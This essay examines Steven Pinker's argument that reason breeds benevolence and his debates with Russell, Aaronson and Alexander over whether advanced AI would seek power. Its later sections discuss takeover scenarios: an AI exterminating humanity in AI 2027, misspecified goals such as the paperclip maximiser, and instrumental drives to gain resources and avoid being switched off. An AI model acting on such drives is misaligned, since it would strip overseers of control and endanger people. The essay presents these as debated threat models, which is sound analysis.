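# Steven Pinker on whether intelligence and reason bring benevolence, in people and in AI

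## The escalator of reason: Pinker's argument about people

Steven Pinker (born 1954) is a Canadian cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who writes popular books on language, the mind and human progress. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) he argued that violence has declined over thousands of years, partly because people came to use reason more. He is also a prominent sceptic of the idea that highly intelligent machines would turn on their makers. He thinks people who fear this mistake a trait of one primate species for a property of intelligence. Pinker doesn't hold that smarter minds are kinder, at least not without conditions, though the two positions together can suggest it. Whether intelligence brings benevolence, in people or in machines, therefore depends largely on what else is in place.

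The book brings together declines in violence over very different timescales. In *A History of Violence*, a talk from shortly before the book's publication, Pinker (2011) described the main ones. Violence caused on average about 15 per cent of the deaths in his samples of prehistoric skeletons, compared with about 3 per cent of deaths worldwide in the twentieth century, including those from genocides and man-made famines. An Englishman today is about a fiftieth as likely to be murdered as one in the Middle Ages. England had 222 capital offences in the eighteenth century and four by 1861.

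Pinker does not think that human nature has improved. When psychologists have asked American students, most have admitted to fantasising, at least occasionally, about killing someone they dislike. In his account, circumstances now bring out different motives in us. He credits states that punish feuding, trade that makes other people worth more alive than dead, the growing influence of women, and the habit of learning about other people's lives through books and travel. He calls the remaining force, "perhaps the most profound", the escalator of reason.

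The name comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that altruism began as an evolved concern for kin and neighbours, and that reasoning then extended it further. People who defend their conduct to the rest of their group have to offer reasons the others can accept, and such reasons don't naturally stop applying at the edge of the group. Singer compared starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Pinker adopted both images, noting that Darwin had the idea of the widening circle first. He distinguishes slightly between them, using the circle for the range of beings we feel for and the escalator for the thinking that makes it hard to keep that range small.

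Pinker argues that reasoning reduces violence in several ways. People caught in a feud tend to exaggerate the other side's malice and their own innocence, so each act of revenge looks like justice to one side and fresh aggression to the other. Someone who can step back from the quarrel sees that the cycle has no end and looks for a way to stop it. Reasoning also removes pretexts for violence. People who stop believing that witches ruin harvests no longer have that reason to burn them.

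Persuasion also requires consistency. If I want you to accept that you shouldn't hurt me, as a reason and not just a plea, I must also accept that I shouldn't hurt you, because the reason doesn't depend on which of us is speaking. Finally, practice in abstract thinking makes it easier to see a stranger as a person instead of a foreigner, and so to ask what it would be like to be on the receiving end of an action.

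### Hume's gap and Pinker's condition

Pinker's argument faces an old objection from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is the slave of the passions. He meant that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, and what will follow if they do, but reason cannot give them the desire itself. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

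Pinker accepts this. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he told Russell, "The ability to reason doesn't by itself give you moral goals." Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, worries about machines with wrongly chosen goals, not machines that wish to dominate. But Pinker added that it doesn't take much to get from reasoning to moral goals, because once our interests depend on how others treat us and we have to persuade them, we can no longer get away with saying that only our own interests count. In 2011 he had given two conditions for this: the reasoner must care about its own well-being, and it must live among other reasoners who can affect that well-being and follow its arguments.

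In *Swords into Syllogisms*, a long review of the book in The New Atlantis, Randal Hendrickson argued that this is not enough to deliver impartiality. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Gary Gutting, in which morality allows people of high station to strike people of low station. A nobleman who agrees that he too could be struck if the roles were reversed is consistent without being an egalitarian. This seems right as a point about logic. Pinker's best answer is probably that the nobleman still has to get the commoner to accept the rule, and that commoners who can argue back, and withhold their labour or riot, tend not to accept it. But then impartiality comes much more from the commoners' power to make trouble than from the logic.

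A standard game shows how much that power matters. Two players meet repeatedly, and in each round each player cooperates or betrays the other. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both betray they get 1 each. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low for someone who is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose that after one betrayal, both players betray in every later round and so get 1 each time. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1−*w*) in total, and betrayal is worth 5 now plus *w*/(1−*w*) later. Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is at least 2/(5−1), or 0.5.

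Even without kindness, a selfish player who looks far enough ahead will cooperate, and a cleverer one will presumably see the benefit sooner.

Now make one player stronger, so that after betraying, this player can still extract *x* per round instead of 1. The threshold becomes 2/(5−*x*). With *x* at 2 it is about 0.67, and with *x* at 2.5 it is 0.8. Once *x* reaches 3, no weight below 1 is enough. A party that can take by force what cooperation would have brought gives up nothing by betraying, however patient it is, and better reasoning only makes that plainer to it. (The stronger party might of course be wrong about its own strength, or might need the trust of some onlooker, and either would pull *x* back down.)

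Hume also considered this case in section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against us. He added that Europeans, because they were so much more powerful than the Indians, had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

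In Hume's account, gentle treatment comes from feeling. Pinker's argument from persuasion gives a strong party no reason to be gentle if it lacks that feeling and doesn't need to persuade anyone.

Still, Pinker's own history includes cases that don't meet his stated condition. Slaves in the British Empire had little power to bargain with Parliament, and animals can't argue at all, yet reformers won laws for both. The reformers persuaded powerful people, who had some sympathy for the victims and disliked being caught in an inconsistency. So victims don't need leverage themselves if somebody else takes up their case and the audience already cares a little. It is unclear how far this can go when the victims have no leverage at all. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker answered "Maybe, but maybe not" when asked whether our descendants will be as horrified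 by meat-eating as we are by slavery.

### Are cleverer people more peaceable?

Pinker's most testable claim concerns the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which the philosopher James Flynn publicized in the 1980s. Scores rose by about three points a decade, with most of the gains in abstract reasoning, such as saying what an inch and a pound have in common, and hardly any in vocabulary or general knowledge. Pinker suggested that the same change improved moral judgement, and called this a moral Flynn effect. To illustrate the attitudes it left behind, he cited statesmen like Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill, who were enlightened by the standards of their day but wrote about other races with open contempt. He was cautious about the idea, calling it "not crazy". Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, went further in Reason's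 *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* and argued that the effect is real.

Part of the evidence comes from the game described above. The economist Garett Jones, in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, the main American admissions test. These are averages for whole institutions, which differ in wealth and culture as well as in test scores, so the result is rather weak evidence about any individual student.

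Shermer relies on a study that did follow individuals. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary and two colleagues compared the intelligence scores of 7,070 Britons born in 1970, taken at age ten, with their attitudes at thirty. The higher scorers were more opposed to racism, more in favour of working women and more socially liberal, and education accounted for only part of the link. Measuring intelligence twenty years before attitudes is a strength of the study, but measuring attitudes by questionnaire is a weakness. Clever people may hold kinder views, or they may learn more quickly which views educated people are supposed to hold, and this design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

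The cleanest test is an experiment by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, published in 2019 as *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They sorted volunteers into groups by their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, then had the members of each group play repeated games with one another for money. In the prisoner's dilemma, higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose towards nearly full in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. Agreeableness, the personality trait one might have expected to matter, had only a temporary effect.

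The results so far fit the escalator argument. But in an earlier version of the work, from 2014, the same three economists also ran a treatment in which each game was likely to end sooner, and there the difference between the groups disappeared. The brighter players had a better grasp of when cooperation would benefit them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they cared more about their partners. The experiment also has no bearing on Hume's case, because none of the players was stronger than the others.

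Other findings count against the moral Flynn effect more directly. In several rich countries, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, in *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), used the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. They found that scores peaked among those born in the mid-1970s and then declined, even between brothers. Norway legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, when many people in the lower-scoring cohorts were already voting. One country doesn't settle the matter, but moral attitudes there can evidently keep moving in Pinker's direction while scores fall. Rising scores also can't easily explain earlier moral progress, since judicial torture had mostly gone from the major powers long before the twentieth-century gains in IQ. Pinker attributes that progress to cheap printing and the spread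 of literacy. This is plausible, but it makes the escalator depend more on what people read and argue about than on how well they solve puzzles.

Sharper reasoners may also simply be better at defending what they already believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. About 75 per cent improved with the cream and 84 per cent without it, though the raw counts make the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers got this right more often. In the other version, the same figures described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the numerate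 did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate.

This striking result may not be robust. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Even so, history offers uglier cases. Hendrickson cites Heinrich Himmler's speech to SS officers at Poznań, in which Himmler used argument to overcome whatever pity his audience still had for the Jews they were killing. The general charge is that Germany before the Nazis was as cultivated as any country on earth. Pinker answers that it had both a cosmopolitan culture and a militarist one, and that the militarists loathed the cosmopolitans and murdered them. That is fair as history, but it also means that a great deal of reasoning doesn't protect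 a society if the people doing it lose.

### Has violence declined?

All of this assumes that there is a decline to explain. For homicide, torture and slavery few critics dispute it. War is another matter.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. A few enormous wars dominate the death toll in any such list, so you can infer little about the underlying danger from decades of quiet. In the more reliable data for the last 500 years, they found that large wars arrive at random at a constant average rate, with no trend. They also estimated that the true average toll of a war is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record, because the worst possible wars have mostly not happened yet.

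Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar view by a different method. In a 2013 study, he counted every threat, display or use of force between states since 1816 and adjusted for states' opportunities to fight, since many newer countries are small, weak and far from most possible enemies. States' willingness to fight rose and fell without a trend (Kordunsky, *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations are Less Warlike*, 2013). The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) summarises his later book, *Only the Dead*, in which he found fewer new conflicts after the Cold War but no long-term decline over 200 years. At a rate of 50 wars a century, he estimated about a 13 per cent chance that a war in the next hundred years would kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population.

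Pinker replied to both men. He told Kordunsky that Braumoeller lumps "trivial shots across the bow" together with wars that kill in large numbers. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he answered an earlier article by Taleb by saying that the absence of war between great powers since the 1950s is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He doubts that it is luck, because conscription, military spending as a share of the economy and conquest of territory declined over the same period. He also pointed out that the other declines he describes follow quite different statistics, and that not even Taleb would expect a sudden return of slave auctions. This last reply seems the strongest, since the abolitions are also the reforms that most plainly came after published arguments for them.

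Since then, the trend in war has gone against Pinker's argument. In 2015, he told students that the decline in violence had reversed only in civil wars (Harvard Gazette, 2015). Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and eight international ones, up from four the year before. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives about 244,600 deaths for the year. Of these, Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, attributes about 76,500 to attacks on civilians and 14,500 to fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. That leaves roughly 154,000 deaths in wars involving a state, or a little under 2 per 100,000 people, about six times the rate of 0.3 that Kordunsky took from Pinker's account in 2013.

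Pinker prefers rates to raw counts because, he argues, a bigger population also contains more potential killers. By that measure, 2025 is still far below the twentieth century, with about 3 deaths per 100,000 people from all conflicts, compared with his estimate of 60 per 100,000 a year for that century, including its genocides and famines. He also never ruled out a reversal. Asked in 2011 what might cause one, he first described a fanatical dictator who takes over a country and decides to re-conquer its neighbours.

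## Pinker's case that smarter machines need not want power

Pinker thinks that people who fear a hostile AI usually imagine something like that dictator, a very intelligent machine with a conqueror's desires. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, he argued that those desires come from our evolutionary history and that intelligence doesn't require them.

Pinker is responding to the fear that machines smarter than us would treat us as we have treated other animals, many of which we have domesticated or exterminated. The fear also draws on how societies with advanced technology have enslaved or wiped out societies without it. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book, Pinker compares this to worrying that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Eagles hunt because they are hungry, and engineers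 had no reason to build that hunger into planes.

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. His chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, describes knowledge as patterns in matter that correspond to states of the world, and reasoning as transforming those patterns in ways that preserve their accuracy. A system pursues a purpose through control, comparing its present state with a goal state and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, with almost no knowledge. A programmer could make a chess program play to lose by reversing the sign of its score, without removing any of its large store of chess knowledge.

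Pinker argues that intelligence and ambition go together in humans because natural selection is competitive. Our reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Designers needn't give AI those goals. They could build something like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, blobby creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

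In a sharper version, quoted in the editor's introduction to the chapter, Pinker says AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". By "parochial" he means specific to one primate species, in which natural selection shaped brain circuits that respond to testosterone. He regards despots and serial killers as products of that history, so he considers them poor evidence about minds in general.

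The remark has annoyed people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, complained in September 2026 that Pinker had been telling the public "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that he was attacking an idea, not the people who held it. His argument can be made without the remark about males, since it doesn't depend on who is afraid.

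Pinker's argument is a good one against the claim that intelligence guarantees hostility. But it relies on the same separation of goals from intelligence as the orthogonality thesis, which many people who fear AI also accept. On that view, a brilliant machine could be a shmoo, but it could just as well be spiteful or indifferent to us. To show that hostility is unlikely, Pinker would need to say which goals machines will actually have, and he can't get that from a definition of intelligence.

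A machine can also be dangerous to people without wanting power over them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, when he wrote *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He noted that humans have driven at least 900 animal species extinct, and that a lust to dominate played a part in only a minority of cases. More often the animals were in the way, or nobody cared enough to protect them.

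Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed minds has also become less clear. Companies now train language models, using a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals, if it has any, line by line. The models also learn from text written by humans, whose minds did evolve. They may not have picked up an alpha male's drives from it, but the fact that they didn't evolve doesn't rule that out.

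### Would the escalator work on a machine?

Perhaps a machine could become kind by reasoning, as Pinker thinks people partly have. In his account, people care what happens to them, depend on others and have to persuade them by argument, but one or more of these might not be true of an AI.

A shmoo lacks the first. It doesn't mind being eaten, so it never has cause to argue that others shouldn't hurt it, and consistency has nothing to extend to anyone else. This creates a tension for anyone who wants to use both of Pinker's arguments. The more completely designers leave out self-interest, the less they have to fear from a machine's ambition, and the less the escalator has to work with. A machine with interests of its own might be more open to moral argument, but it would also have something to compete with us for. (Pinker doesn't contradict himself here, because he hasn't claimed that the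 escalator would work on machines.)

Pinker stresses that machines still depend on people. Without human cooperation, he writes, an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip for itself but then needs people to manufacture it, in a plant that requires enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world and rooms behind airlocks. This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover, but a weaker one against a takeover over decades. As in the repeated game, dependence restrains the stronger party only while it lasts, and people are building such plants anyway and may hand more and more of the work in them to machines.

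Pinker argues that people who try to persuade others become more impartial because their listeners notice when they make exceptions for themselves. A chatbot may also need to persuade people, but if it could do so by flattery, or by telling each person something different, it would be under much less pressure to be consistent. In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker listed systems designed to fool people among the real dangers of AI.

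Pinker's optimism about machines rests mostly on the people who build and govern them. He argues in the 2019 chapter that a society in which information flows freely can correct its mistakes and direct technology to human purposes. His main example is surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a class that included Pinker not to work on speech recognition, because the only use he could imagine for it was government eavesdropping. Pinker answers that norms and institutions, rather than technology, explain almost all of the variation in freedom of thought. He points out that inquisitors needed only quills and inkwells to persecute people, and that Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism when the wireless was the most advanced medium, while the countries with the most advanced technology today get the best scores for democracy and human rights.

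That is a reasonable case against technological determinism, though China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang suggests that better tools can make a bad institution much more effective. The bigger problem is that cameras and microphones have no goals, so evidence about how societies handle them may not carry over to systems that act on their own. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody could switch off is "Don't build one." This would be enough if there were only one builder, but with several rivals, each has to trust the others to follow the same advice.

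### One power or many gadgets?

Pinker also doubts that a machine could become as powerful as the stories require, whatever it wanted. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a set of modules, each able to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People can charm mates and bring up children, while computers can simulate the climate, which people can't do, but haven't been programmed to charm mates. So he considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a potion, of which animals have a little, humans have more and future machines will have an unlimited supply.

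The gadgets also need knowledge, which a system has to get by proposing explanations and testing them against a world that moves at its own pace. Even all the data on the internet is finite.

Aaronson admitted in 2022 that he couldn't define superintelligence, so he offered the example of a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of sped-up copies of other scientists and artists, added to it, would quickly become the main intellectual force on earth. If brains are computers of a kind, as Pinker believes, all this is possible in principle and the remaining questions are about engineering.

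Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein went astray in quantum physics, and in politics he thought only a world government could save humanity. Thinking faster would have led him to give the same advice sooner. Pinker added that speed has limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If there are 2ⁿ theories that take *n* bits to write down, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits longer, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

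But Einstein didn't search blindly. Aaronson called the objection a "switcheroo", since the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for skipping nearly all the bad theories, plus the extra speed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had joined the wider discussion, commented that a mediocre scientist of 1910, sped up a thousand times, would write thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have produced after general relativity, which is a fair doubt given how little came of Einstein's later decades of work.

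Pinker's best reply was that experiments take time however fast the scientists think. Let *f* be the share of a research project that consists of thinking. If a machine does that part a thousand times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/1000). That factor is about 2 when *f* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 91 when it is 0.99. So Pinker is right that science as a whole wouldn't go a thousand times faster. But a tenfold gain would be enormous, and in some fields progress depends mostly on new ideas. In pure mathematics, for example, *f* is close to 1. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, pointed out that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it.

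### Pinker's forecasts and AI's record

The argument resumed in autumn 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in his letter of 26 September, saying that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and "engage the psychology of dominance". He suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He also repeated that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others.

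Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that his own worry doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just short of human ability.

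Alexander offered evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. He cites studies that report something similar in rats, primates and birds. He also says that among AI models from different generations, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

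The animal studies are uneven. The bird study he cites, by Evan MacLean and colleagues, measured self-control on two tasks, a much narrower trait than general intelligence. Each generation of AI models has generally had more computing power and data than the last, so scores could rise together even if quite separate mechanisms produced them. Pinker had already compared *g* to horsepower in 2022, as a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how cars move. That seems right, but a driver can expect a car with more horsepower to overtake without understanding engines. Alexander's argument only requires that the abilities rise together as companies build bigger models, and broadly they have.

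He also accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at every stage, that AI would get any more intelligent. This overstates what Pinker wrote. In the 2018 Popular Science extract, Pinker said that AI programs "will surely get better". But he also said that the concept of an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across the board, was barely coherent. He said he knew of no projects to build one, although the founders of the AI company DeepMind had been pursuing one since 2010.

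In the 2019 chapter, Pinker described AI as "nowhere near achieving general intelligence" and as limited to problems that needed no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning. He was describing AI at the time, and he gave these limits as a reason to doubt a sudden takeover. That description no longer holds. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

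Pinker's 2022 forecast was more specific. The psychologist Gary Marcus had found that early GPT models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. In the essay that Aaronson published, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge training sets would at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. Pinker also wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and people were soon using it for both.

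In a 2023 interview that Alexander quotes, Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR measured length by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks were in software. On this measure, at least, AI has improved exponentially.

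Pinker's theory of intelligence doesn't depend on these forecasts. He said in 2022 that even if scaling removed the blunders, that wouldn't show the models were approaching general intelligence. But a theory compatible with either outcome gives little reassurance about what machines will be able to do. Aaronson had asked him to suppose that every AI kept to a narrow goal, such as making a hit romantic comedy or writing a witty popular book about cognitive science, and achieved it better than the best humans. People would then be living in "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home", whether or not anyone called the machines generally intelligent.

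### Alexander's own forecasts

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), Pinker turned to Alexander's predictions. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI supplies cures for most diseases, ends poverty and lifts the Dow Jones index past a million, about twenty times its level when Pinker wrote. The AI decides that people are in its way and, in mid-2030, kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

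Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the authors had called the most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI, was about six weeks away. He also acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later. In their story, the extinction comes three years after the AI arrives. People can soon check the forecast for 2027, unlike most of Pinker's doubts.

He also objects more generally to such stories. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him on people who build a long chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Each dubious assumption makes the whole story less likely, though added detail can make a vivid story feel more believable. Ten independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only about an 11 per cent chance of all coming true. This is a strong objection to the exact plot of *AI 2027* but a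 weaker one to the general worry, since different chains of events could also end in disaster.

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five in one post and one in three in another. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). In an earlier essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that a probability for a unique event measures how confident somebody feels, because we can't replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes. He also thinks the figures tend to run high, because frightening scenarios come easily to mind and people who spread fear can seem more responsible than those who stay calm. The twofold difference between Alexander's figures when expressed as odds (1 to 4 and 1 to 2) rather supports Pinker's point.

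Subjective probabilities can still be useful, because over many questions you can check whether the events a forecaster calls 20 per cent likely happen about a fifth of the time. This helps only a little with extinction, where there is no series of past cases and skill at shorter-range questions may not transfer. But Pinker was also judging a probability without frequencies when he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in September.

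His appeal to expert opinion has held up less well. In 2018 he wrote that most experts in AI weren't greatly worried about the danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. The researchers may share a bias, and the survey doesn't show that 10 per cent is the right figure. Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than on probabilities. By Robbins's account, both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban.

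## Stuart Russell's reply: the danger is a wrong goal, not a wish to dominate

Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, worries that people will give the wrong goal to a machine that is very good at achieving goals. He doesn't expect machines to develop a lust for power. In a June 2020 conversation with Pinker for the Future of Life Institute, he called that idea a straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker about extinction risks who thought it was the problem.

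The charge is only partly fair. Pinker had already said that the more common scenario was "collateral damage" from a machine pursuing some other goal. He also pointed out that one of his examples, an AI that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, came from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019).

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, had made a wider version of the charge. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres (2018) went through part of *Enlightenment Now* almost sentence by sentence and accused Pinker of attacking positions that hardly anyone holds. Torres objected, for instance, that Pinker set pessimists against optimists, although many of the people who worry most about extinction also hope that technology will end disease and ageing. Pinker answered that he wasn't comparing apocalyptic science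 fiction with utopian science fiction, and that he worries about things like climate change and nuclear war.

The strongest point in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019) concerns Russell himself. Torres reported that Pinker had listed Russell among the experts who publicly doubted that AI threatened an existential catastrophe, and that Russell called this "an incorrect characterization". Pinker replied that Russell had also given reasons for optimism, including five ways of managing the risks. But Russell could propose ways to manage the risks and still believe that a catastrophe was possible. In *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who admired the rest of the book found Torres's critique "scattergun" but still thought Pinker had drastically misrepresented Russell.

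Pinker also accused people like Russell of a "two-step", in which they imagine an outlandish machine with no safeguards and then announce that it needs them. He and Russell spent much of their conversation arguing about whether the safeguards are obvious.

### Goals with something left out

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions that score best on it. If the objective leaves out things the designers care about, it is a misspecified goal. Pinker's 2019 chapter lists well-known examples. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, which learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In Nick Bostrom's version, a machine that makes paperclips uses up all the matter it can reach, including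 people.

Pinker calls such stories self-refuting. He says they assume that people who could design an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of everything without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains would be too stupid to see that nobody wanted that. The ability to choose well between conflicting goals, he argues, "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

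Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. Russell seems to be right, since Pinker's own definition of intelligence does not specify a goal. By that definition, a machine that finds an ingenious way to turn a city into paperclips is very intelligent. It might even understand that its makers would hate the result, but that gives it no reason to stop unless its goal refers to what they want. Pinker's argument is stronger for machines built to follow instructions in ordinary language, because they have to work out what the speaker meant, and a more intelligent machine should do that better.

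Pinker also objected that nobody builds anything with only one goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called this a red herring because a machine with many goals still needs a way to trade them off, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. Designers could include a thousand terms in the objective and still leave out a million they never thought of. For example, he said, people don't put the colour of the sky on lists of human values, but many would be upset if something turned it orange with pink stripes.

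A machine can use up anything its designers leave out of its objective. Suppose it has 10 units of a resource to divide between *x* and *y*, two things people care about, but its objective counts only *x*. It puts all 10 units into *x* and none into *y*. If the true value to people is √*x* + √*y*, this split gives them about 3.16, compared with 4.47 for an even split.

The loss is smaller when the machine counts more of the things people value, but it still gives nothing to whatever it leaves out. If people also value a third thing, *z*, and the machine values *x* and *y* correctly but ignores *z*, it gives 5 units each to *x* and *y* and none to *z*. The result is worth 4.47, whereas an even three-way split would be worth 5.48. The loss has shrunk from 29 per cent to 18, which is some support for Pinker's confidence in machines with many goals. But this assumes that people can do without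 *z*. If *z* were breathable air, multiplying the three amounts might be more accurate than adding their square roots, and the outcome would then be worth nothing.

The harm also depends on how powerful the machine is. In the example with two things, if the machine starts from an even split but can move only one unit, the split becomes 6 and 4, and people lose about half of 1 per cent. The objective is just as wrong as before, but hardly anyone would notice. So a good record with weak machines may not carry over to strong ones, and Russell expects the problem to grow as AI improves.

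Pinker doubted that anyone needed the warning, asking who would build an all-powerful machine with the sole goal of making people happy. Russell compared the example to the philosopher G. E. Moore's objections to defining good as pleasure, which nobody dismissed as naive. Russell uses such examples to show that simple answers fail, and he invited Pinker to write out the correct objective for a superintelligent machine. Pinker didn't offer one. He preferred that people build tools for specific problems, which would avoid much of the difficulty if companies built only those. In his 2026 letter to Alexander, Pinker still put the paperclip machine first among the scenarios he finds preposterous.

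### The iPhone and the bee

A machine can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for other goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and to keep running. A paperclip machine, for example, makes more paperclips if it has more steel and computing power, and if nobody turns it off. Aims like these are called instrumental subgoals because they serve a further goal.

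Pinker called the argument about survival fallacious, pointing out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet or lets the battery run down. Someone could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power fell, he said, but "We wouldn't buy one." The iPhone does show that a complex system needn't try to preserve itself, but an iPhone doesn't plan. It can't foresee that the toilet will stop it from delivering messages, so it can't act to prevent that. Phones do warn their owners when the battery is low, but only because engineers anticipated that a dead phone would be useless. The more a machine works out for itself what its task requires, the less it resembles a phone in this respect.

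His other example was a bee that stings someone, loses its barbed stinger and dies. Natural selection has shaped it to protect the colony, even when doing so kills it. This refutes the claim that an intelligent system must preserve itself no matter what, which is how Pinker stated the argument. But in Omohundro's argument, survival is a means to a goal, and a system would give it up when dying served that goal better. The bee does this, and it is still dangerous to anyone who tries to take the honey.

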